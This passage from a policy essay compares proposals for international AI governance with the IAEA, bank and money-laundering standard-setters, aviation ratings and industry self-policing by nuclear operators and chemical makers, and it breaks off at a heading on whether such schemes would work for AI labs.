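Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, but in 1991 it was found to have been running an extensive nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors had missed because they looked only where the rules allowed. When the 1971 system was negotiated, West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries wanted to limit intrusion, partly because they feared industrial espionage. The rules therefore covered only material in plants that a government had declared, and in normal operation inspectors could visit only agreed "strategic points" within those plants. Fischer calls these two limits crucial. They allowed Iraq to remain a member in good standing while it kept its weapons work outside the areas open to inspection.

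The agency first made changes that needed no new permission, such as taking swabs at sites inspectors could already enter to look for traces of undeclared work. Other changes went into the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. The protocol gives the agency more information about a country's nuclear activities and access to more places. The agency concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has a protocol in force. Otherwise, its conclusion covers only the material the government has declared.

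A protocol also needs the government's agreement, and Iran never brought its protocol into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its basic safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, agreed in September to let inspections resume, and cancelled that agreement in November.

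Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the attacks. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

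The agency's record is better than this episode suggests. Before the attacks, it had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of Iran's most dangerous uranium, about 98%, in a country the Board had just found in breach. No one outside the labs knows nearly as much about the world's frontier models. But after the bombing damaged the plants, the agency no longer knew where the uranium was, and it could not make Iran let inspectors back in.

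The agency does this work cheaply. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, of which €171.4 million is for verification, and total resources of €759 million, including voluntary contributions and money it has yet to raise. The agency counted 180 member states in mid-2025, and ABC17 News reported 181 members and about 2,500 staff that December. According to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the agency had only enough money in June 2026 to last until mid-August, and more than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid that year's contributions.

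### The nuclear bargain and who escaped it

Countries accepted inspection largely because they wanted nuclear technology and fuel in return. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, all of which required safeguards. India and its allies distrusted international controls and, according to Fischer, accepted them only when it became clear that the United States would not otherwise share its civilian technology. The NPT increased the pressure by forbidding its members to supply nuclear material to a non-member without safeguards. The United States could not legally keep fuelling West German, Italian and Belgian reactors unless those countries ratified the treaty.

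Altman's offer of AI models to countries that follow the rules differs from the nuclear bargain in what the recipient gets. Ordinary reactor fuel is low-enriched uranium, and the agency estimates that turning it into bomb parts takes between three months and a year, which gives inspectors time to notice. An AI model capable enough to help design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen the same day, and only the safeguards built into the model would prevent this.

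The nuclear bargain was also unequal. The NPT requires no inspections in the five states it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. West Germany and Japan complained that their companies would have inspectors in their plants while American, British and French competitors would not. The five have since made "voluntary offers" that let the agency inspect selected civilian sites, but they can withdraw material from inspection. They also promised to work towards disarmament in exchange for the other states' restraint, but Fischer says disarmament had stopped by the end of the 1990s.

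An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect the wrong countries. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which would be the natural candidates for exemption. Inspectors could visit data centres in France and Canada whenever the rules allowed, but those in California or Beijing only by invitation. The IAEA was designed to stop a dangerous technology from spreading to new countries, but the heads of the labs also worry about what developers in the leading countries might build.

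The nuclear powers limited their own arsenals through separate treaties. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, capped each side at 6,000 deployed warheads. The treaty with China that Anthropic has suggested would follow that pattern, which fits a race between two leaders better than the IAEA model does.

### Uranium, weights and chips

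All of the agency's bookkeeping depends on the fact that plutonium can't be copied. If a kilogram leaves a plant, the accounts are a kilogram short. But a model's weights are a file that fits on a few hard drives, and a thief can take a perfect copy while leaving the original in place. An inspector could therefore find every file where it should be and still not know whether one had been stolen. Once a developer has published the weights, guarding the original file no longer keeps them from anyone.

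Private ownership is less of an obstacle than people often assume. Companies also ran many of the reactors in West Germany and Japan, so the agency made its agreements with governments, which answered for the companies on their territory. Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. AI labs guard their training methods at least as closely as German reactor builders guarded their trade secrets, and the concessions to secrecy in 1971 left the gap that Iraq used.

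The nearest equivalent of fissile material is the specialised chips that labs use to train models. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, only a few companies make the advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a verification system based on these facts. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if labs build it with current methods.

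Under the plan, governments would first find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and spies. They would track new ones from the factory. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would try to tell whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually do this, but until someone develops them, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Labs would find that far more intrusive than escorted visits with a week's notice.

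The limit of 16 chips would work well against large secret projects. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so a cluster of 16 running at half speed would need around four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the agreement bans training. But the same cluster would reach 10²² operations, above which developers must get approval, in about two weeks. Someone could use a run of that size to further train an already capable open-weight model. Counting chips would not reveal the run, so the authorities would have to rely on informants.

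Research is harder still to inspect. Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations, so a threshold that is safe today may not be in two years. By contrast, the agency's figure of 25 kg for uranium-235 has not changed since 1980. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, drawing on experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. A government can forbid a company to publish or pursue such work, but researchers need very little equipment to come up with new methods. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, and the rest of the plan depends on it more each year as algorithms improve.

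### Draft treaties to halt superintelligence

Verification of this kind could support a modest agreement, such as a duty to report large training runs. Scher and colleagues want it to support a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Existing AI could stay in use, but new training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. That limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its governing council. Each would also run its own checks on the other.

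*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns similar ideas into legal articles. The book's two authors are also at MIRI, so the resemblance between the plans is not independent support for either. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. A simple majority could order a surprise inspection, and no country would have a veto. Members would have 120 days to move their large clusters into declared facilities. The agency's head could tighten the limits on training immediately, but the council would have to approve the change within 30 days.

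The draft deals with problems familiar from nuclear control. It forbids members to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring, much as nuclear inspectors check for fuel borrowed from other sites. It also adopts majority voting to avoid the veto, which Baruch tried and failed to eliminate when only one country had the bomb. It is hard to see why Washington or Beijing would now let eight other governments send inspectors into its best data centres.

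The two plans would also need a better record than the IAEA's. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after joining and then leaving. People generally still consider the NPT a success because many more countries might have built them otherwise. The draft treaty's annotations compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass nuclear exchange. If that comparison is right, one country leaving and building a superintelligence, as North Korea did with nuclear weapons, would be enough to defeat the plans' purpose.

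Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some new openings for authoritarian power. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and because they think alignment research is too immature to lower it in time. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, or who expects to learn how to control superintelligence by building up to it gradually, would find these sacrifices absurd. For people who accept the 10% estimate, the stronger objection is practical. Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make their plan less effective before it does.

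### What it took to build the agency

The IAEA's early history gives some support for starting with a weak AI forum. Its inspections in the 1960s were narrow, and inspectors deferred to host states, but they gave the NPT's negotiators a tested system to build on. An AI body without legal powers could do similar groundwork by agreeing on how to count computing power, or by testing chip monitoring in the data centres of labs that volunteer. An industry-led body could do much of this too, and its members would know the equipment better than any government.

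A treaty backed by both superpowers turned the groundwork into an inspectorate. Fischer, who spent his career at the agency, writes that the effectiveness of safeguards "largely depended on American initiatives and support", and they made little headway until Moscow came to support them. Companies can supply neither a treaty nor superpower backing. An association of American labs has no right to enter a Chinese data centre, or even an American one whose owner has not joined, and it cannot take a government to the Security Council. Nuclear operators have their own bodies that inspect members' plants for safety, but nobody relies on those to find a hidden weapons programme.

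The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections partly because they would apply to other countries. Both feared a West German bomb, and neither had to open its own weapons plants. The United States and China could probably agree for similar reasons to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Limiting their own labs would require a greater concession, and they would have less time to negotiate it. The NPT entered into force thirteen years after the agency opened, while even the latest of the median forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite has AI automating AI research by 2033.

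## Banking and aviation bodies that bind through market access

Most countries follow international rules on bank capital, money laundering and air safety, although the bodies that write those rules cannot fine a bank or ground an aircraft. National authorities enforce the rules by making foreign companies' access to their markets, such as a banking licence or permission to land, depend on meeting the international standard. The main financial bodies have never had a treaty, whereas the IAEA needed one before it could inspect most countries.

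### How bank capital rules spread

The West German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, disrupting currency markets well beyond Germany. The Group of Ten's central bankers responded by founding the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, based at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, an early aim was that no bank should escape supervision by operating across borders. A 1975 agreement divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between supervisors in the home and host countries.

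The committee's best-known rule followed the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, when supervisors worried that the big international banks had too little capital, the money that shareholders lose before depositors do. A country that raised its requirement alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage, so the committee agreed on a common minimum in July 1988. AI labs give much the same reason for wanting a common rule on testing. By the end of 1992, banks were to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. A $100 million loan at full weight needs $8 million of capital, and at half weight it needs $4 million.

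The accord became law only where national regulators made it so. They did this in the member countries and eventually, according to the BIS, in virtually all countries with active international banks. Many of those countries had no part in writing the accord, but they had good reasons to adopt it, because a foreign bank needs a licence to open a branch in London or New York, and the supervisors there can ask how well its home country regulates it.

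The rule later came to depend partly on banks' own risk estimates, a weakness that matters for AI. From the late 1990s, banks could use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses, if their supervisor approved the model. The second accord, Basel II, extended this approach in 2004 after almost six years of preparation and extensive consultation with the banks. This tempted banks to underestimate their risks. If a supervisor accepts a model that weights a $1 billion portfolio at 50% instead of 100%, the bank needs $40 million of capital instead of $80 million. The banks went into the 2008 crisis with too much debt, and the committee later found what the BIS calls "a worrying degree of variability" in how they calculated their risks. In 2017 the committee added a floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement.

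A lab that designs its own test for biological risk has a similar incentive to find that its model is safe. An AI standards body could copy the floor by letting labs use their own tests but also requiring every model to pass a common one.

Members of the Basel Committee agree to apply its standards in full, but they adopted Basel II on different timetables. In 2012 the committee began peer reviews in which members check whether each other's national rules match the text of Basel III. By 2016 it had reviewed the capital rules of every member, and many had brought their rules closer to the standard during the reviews.

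The Financial Stability Board, to which Carney compared the AI forum, works in a similar way across the whole financial system. It replaced a forum with a narrower mandate that the G7 created in 1999. The FSB describes its policies as not legally binding, and it relies on monitoring, peer review and publicity to get its members to carry them out. It can work this way because the officials who agree to a policy also run the authorities that apply it.

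### What a place on the grey list costs

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, puts more pressure on outsiders. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries founded it, and its network now covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Assessors examine whether a country has the right laws and whether they work in practice. In the current round, each country gets a list of the main improvements it must make within three years, according to FATF (2026).

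FATF puts countries with serious gaps on one of two public lists. A country on the "grey list" has agreed to an action plan and reports on its progress. Kenya's plan, for example, includes more money-laundering prosecutions and better records of who controls trusts. The "black list" is for countries with the most serious gaps. As of October 2026, it contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

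National law gives the black list its force. British banks and other regulated firms must make extra checks on customers based in a black-listed country. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) tells them to consult FATF's own list, which can change three times a year. FATF can therefore change British banks' duties without a vote in Parliament.

FATF's *grey list* (2026), which named 22 countries and territories in June, carries no such sanction. It does not call for extra checks on those listed, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks may do so anyway, because customers in a listed country cost more to check and bring more risk of trouble with regulators. A bank with little business there may decide to leave.

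Estimates of the damage from grey-listing vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large fall in money coming into listed countries. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* gives the average fall as 7.6% of GDP. The law firm also cites an analysis of payments between 2004 and 2014, in which listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no matching drop in money going out. Several older studies, including one of 38 tax havens, found little or no effect.

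The effect of listing is hard to isolate because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which also put off investors. Banks may also pull out during the evaluation, before the listing. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to address both problems. They compared each country's flows with those predicted from a large set of economic variables, and separately looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year.

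This estimate is more careful than the earlier ones, but also narrower. Lagarda and Verastegui wanted to measure what the formal listing adds, so they left out whatever banks had already done during the evaluation. The full cost of failing an evaluation is probably higher. They also found that countries recover only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Emerging and developing economies bore most of the losses.

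The pressure of grey listing does produce reforms, according to *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023), a briefing from U4 Helpdesk, an anti-corruption research service. Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not measure whether it reduces money laundering. The process is also slow. The Democratic Republic of the Congo joined the list in October 2022 and left it four years later. Haiti has been on it since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines. If an AI forum took four years to get a country to comply, AI models would have changed greatly in the meantime.

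### How Mexico lost its aviation rating

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, is based on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. ICAO sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each government oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. But it can't ban an airline. Countries do that themselves, and the United States does so most systematically.

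The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates the aviation authority of every country whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. Category 1 means that the authority meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means that it doesn't. A poor rating is harder to dismiss as American interference because the FAA applies standards that the country has already accepted as an ICAO member, rather than the FAA's own regulations.

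The FAA has downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating twice, first in 2010. Mexico later regained its rating, but the FAA reassessed its aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and found several failings. On 25 May 2021 it returned Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own names and flight codes.

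The FAA then sent experts several times over the next two years to help Mexico fix the problems. After seven FAA reviews, Mexico was still at least months away from recovering its rating, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*. The government improved its aircraft inspections and pilot medical checks, among other things, and the FAA restored Category 1 in September 2023, which allowed Mexican airlines to add routes again.

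The FAA rated Mexico's regulator, so even a well-run Mexican airline couldn't expand until the government improved its oversight. That gave the airlines a reason to want a stronger regulator, and Airways reports that the industry worked with the government and Congress to meet the standards. The penalty was also mild enough to use against a neighbour and major trading partner. The FAA might have hesitated to impose a complete ban, which would have stranded passengers in both countries.

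The FAA has an obvious conflict of interest, since a downgrade stops Mexican airlines from adding flights on routes where they compete with American airlines. A downgrade also hurts American airlines through lost joint ticket sales, which may discourage abuse. Other governments can compare the FAA's judgement with ICAO's separate audits. A US-led AI forum would need a similar outside check if American officials rated countries whose labs compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

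### Certifying countries instead of labs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system of this kind for AI. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Under the plan, an International AI Organization would write minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. Certifying labs and models would remain the job of national regulators.

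They sketch a set of standards based on three licences. A lab would need the first to train or release a model whose training takes more than a certain amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations. The MIRI researchers would ban training above that amount, but here the lab would have to tell its regulator about the project in advance and have the model's risks evaluated. Companies that train large models would need a second licence, which would depend partly on their security. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and they could not rent computing power to unlicensed labs. A country too small to run its own AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

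Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to such a country. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually find it costly to punish a rule-breaker and hope that others will do it, but under this condition a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, others could leave in turn.

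Altman's forum would also exchange access for compliance, but it would mainly threaten countries that want to use American models. The certification plan's main advantage is that it would also threaten the countries that make the models. If Washington failed to regulate its labs, they would lose foreign customers and would then have the same reason as the Mexican airlines to want a better regulator at home.

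It also avoids a difficulty with an AI version of the IAEA, because American officials would inspect American labs and no foreign inspectors would need to enter a data centre in California. Some secrets could still leak through the standards. To keep the threshold of 10²⁴ operations up to date, the organisation would have to know roughly how fast the labs' algorithms were improving. Trager and colleagues suggest letting only a few staff see such information, as the IAEA does with national intelligence.

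The United States might be the first important country to fail certification. A certifier would check whether the national regulator can make labs comply, and CAISI can't. Other governments would then have to shut out American AI, which few seem likely to do. When the FAA downgraded Mexico, American travellers could still fly with other airlines, but a country that blocked American frontier models would have few substitutes, the best of which are Chinese. Companies in many industries also use these models to write software, so a ban covering whole supply chains could apply to a very wide range of ordinary goods.

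A penalty closer to Category 2 would be more realistic. Certified countries could let their businesses keep using the American models they already had but block new ones until the United States had a working regulator. This would cause much less disruption at first but would still worry a lab whose models are out of date within months.

Border controls also work less well on software than on physical goods, as Trager and colleagues accept. An airliner has to land somewhere and a bank transfer has to pass through other banks, but anyone can download an open-weight model from an uncertified country and run it at home. The export side of the plan is stronger because officials can stop a shipment of chips. Even so, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, since governments also restrict chip exports for geopolitical reasons. China could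 therefore meet every standard and still not get them, a defect that Altman's offer shares.

### Rules for countries without a vote

The financial bodies were effective partly because they were small. Supervisors from about a dozen rich countries could agree on the 8% rule within months of publishing a draft, and the rest of the world then had to accept it. The Basel Committee has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, but most countries are still not members. FATF applies its standards worldwide, but most of the governments it judges belong only to regional partner bodies. Nigeria, which was on the grey list until October 2025, now attends FATF's meetings as a guest.

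Some countries are also harder to punish than others. FATF suspended Russia's membership after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia is on neither the grey list nor the black list. Grey-listing does the most harm to emerging economies that depend on foreign money, so the system is strongest against governments with the least say in its rules. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this seriously weakens its claim to legitimacy. ICAO does better because nearly every country is a member, though only countries with large aviation markets can do much to enforce its standards.

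Trager and colleagues would give board seats to the most advanced AI countries, to less advanced ones, and to technical experts and civil society. They also think the body may have to begin with a few like-minded governments, which would trust one another more and could move faster, but they recognise that countries outside this club would be less willing to accept its standards. Before closing its markets to those countries, the club could reduce the problem by publishing its drafts and setting out how others could join.

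All the bodies described here belong to governments or public authorities. Banks lobbied the Basel Committee, and Basel II gave the banks' own models a larger role. But *International organizations*, a page from the Polish financial regulator KNF, confirms that the committee's members are all central banks and banking supervisors. After the crisis, the supervisors could tighten the rules without the banks' consent. An association of AI labs would need its members' agreement to make a similar change, and it could not keep a lab that refused out of any country's market.

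## Industries that policed themselves: nuclear operators and chemical makers

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s through an association they are not legally required to join. Chemical companies started a programme with similar aims in the same decade, but its members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. Both industries had lost the public's trust after a disaster, and both let company executives run the scheme. The nuclear association had inspectors and the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator, while the chemical companies assessed themselves.

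### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to police "its own standards of excellence." That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and published one of the fullest public descriptions of its methods.

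At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where it looked at maintenance, engineering and training and watched operators handle simulated problems. INPO avoided checklists, which encourage people to tick boxes. It also paid industry salaries, which government inspectorates usually can't match. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, and each utility contributed according to how many reactors it owned.

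INPO graded every site from 1, the best, to 5, and kept the grades from the public. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1 and most of the others got a 2. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, and one former nuclear chief compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

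Bad grades also cost utilities money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures the plants against damage and lost power, may look at the grades in INPO's office, and it charges better plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and as of the commission's report none had tried. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one plant causes enough harm to the public, the owners of all the others must help pay for it. The commentator Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise that they were, in effect, each other's insurers.

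Finally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants and can shut them down. The political scientist Joseph Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness owes a lot to Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric operated. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board, and the utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

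In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5. The managers became defensive. Pate wrote to the chief executive again, sent a small team to check on progress, and met him and Austin privately in April 1986. The government had no more success. In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors. That autumn INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to a 4.

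The plant kept running throughout. According to the oil spill commission, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO's concerns prompted the one at Peach Bottom. Pate gives a different account, in which the company put six General Electric engineers on shift in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management without result, then went to the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) records that the NRC confirmed reports of operators sleeping and leaving the control room unattended, and ordered the reactors shut on 31 March 1987, about fifteen months after INPO had given the plant its lowest grade. In Pate's chronology, the sleeping comes up only after the NRC has acted, and inspectors who arrive on a known date are unlikely to find anyone asleep.

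INPO had much more influence once the plant needed the NRC's permission to reopen. At the company's request, it set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a plan that August without properly consulting the panel, and largely blamed the operators. INPO told the board committee that any changes were unlikely to last, and gave the plant another rating of 5. In December it asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company refused at first, then let an INPO manager read the interviews, which described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

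Pate wrote in January 1988 that the company had punished the operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked for copies of the letter to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. In March the company named a new president and announced that its chairman would retire, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's costs at about $250 million, about 200 times the record $1.25 million fine that went with the shutdown.

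INPO saw the problem more than two years before the shutdown and correctly blamed senior management, but it could not make the company act. Executives lost their jobs over its criticism only after the NRC had closed the plant.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants ran about 60% of the time after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the oil spill commission reports a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed study of the change, describes INPO as highly successful. The title refers to the utilities' discovery that the worst of them could ruin the rest. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island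 unto itself".

INPO's contribution is hard to separate from everything else that changed, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers another explanation, that plants became safer when the government separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve plants that stood idle 40% of the time. However, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), a 1998 MIT model showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

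The absence of another serious accident is weaker evidence than it seems. About a hundred reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. With no accidents in that time, the usual statistical test rules out only rates above about one accident per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 15 years for a fleet of that size.

People in the industry also disagree about how much credit INPO deserves. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in an interview that the utilities deserve "the bulk of the credit" (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO made today's safety possible and that its inspections are far more intrusive than the government's. But Nieh was also citing the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections, and fewer inspections would weaken the backstop that INPO needed at Peach Bottom. INPO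 probably deserves substantial credit for better training and daily operation, which it inspects most closely, but outsiders can't check this against its grades because they are secret.

### The same method without a common regulator

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators extended peer inspection to the rest of the world by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It had a London office and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. By 2011, every commercial operator was a member, according to *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), a talk by the association's managing director.

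WANO's staff have been able to visit reactors in countries that might not admit each other's government officials. Staff from its Atlanta centre, which INPO runs, visit a reactor at Shidao Bay in China several times a year, according to Gallier. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led several utilities to move from the Moscow centre to the Paris one, but they stayed in the association. WANO is now developing a centre in Shanghai. If American and Chinese engineers can inspect reactors together, they could perhaps inspect some AI safety measures together too, although nuclear operators in different countries, unlike AI companies, rarely compete for customers.

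But WANO's members have no regulator or insurer in common, so each country decides what consequences its operators face for a bad review. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A month later WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said that the industry had been overconfident. In *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (Physics Today, 2011), he explains that WANO had applied the lessons of past accidents to the operation of reactors but not to their design. Safety reviews also often assumed that only one reactor at a site would fail.

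WANO's managing director, George Felgate, admitted that reviewing each plant once every six years was not enough and that WANO needed to hold members to their commitments, according to World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation*. But he still thought a full design review would be outside the scope of a peer visit. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* lists five reforms the board approved that October, including a wider scope and changes to peer review. In a presentation to the IAEA, Stricker also called for a "credible regulator" that WANO would complement. Japan's nuclear regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

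More frequent visits might not have prevented the Fukushima accident. Peer inspectors are good at noticing when a plant falls below the industry's usual practice, but they are less likely to question an assumption that their own plants share. AI labs train their models in broadly similar ways, so inspectors on loan from one lab could easily miss a danger common to all the labs.

### Responsible Care and its missing sanctions

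In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. In the industry's own polls, the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. The practices required steps such as running a programme to reduce waste, but did not specify how much waste to cut. Companies set their own targets, graded their own progress and sent the results to the association once a year. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but in the first decade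 never did so for failing to meet the requirements.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether chemical makers' self-regulation worked without penalties. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. American law required the plants to report their releases of a long list of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year, and averaged the results for each company.

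The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and dirtier than similar companies that didn't. Between 1990 and 1996, members also improved more slowly relative to their sectors. This second finding is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, though that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The study found no sign that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress.

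The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at non-members, shielding members from pressure that might have made them improve. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the general problem that bad performers join to look better, and members who know that nobody is checking do less than they promised.

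In 2005, the association began to require third-party certification, which should have fixed the problem if a lack of outside checking was the cause. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a modest benefit, but the emissions result is harder to dismiss.

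A likely reason is that auditors checked whether companies had the right management system, and a company can have an excellent system for meeting an easy target. Google's proposed FARO could have the same weakness. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reported that nearly 1,200 plants undergo third-party audits and that members had cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, it is impossible to tell whether the programme contributed to that reduction.

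### Would it work for AI labs?

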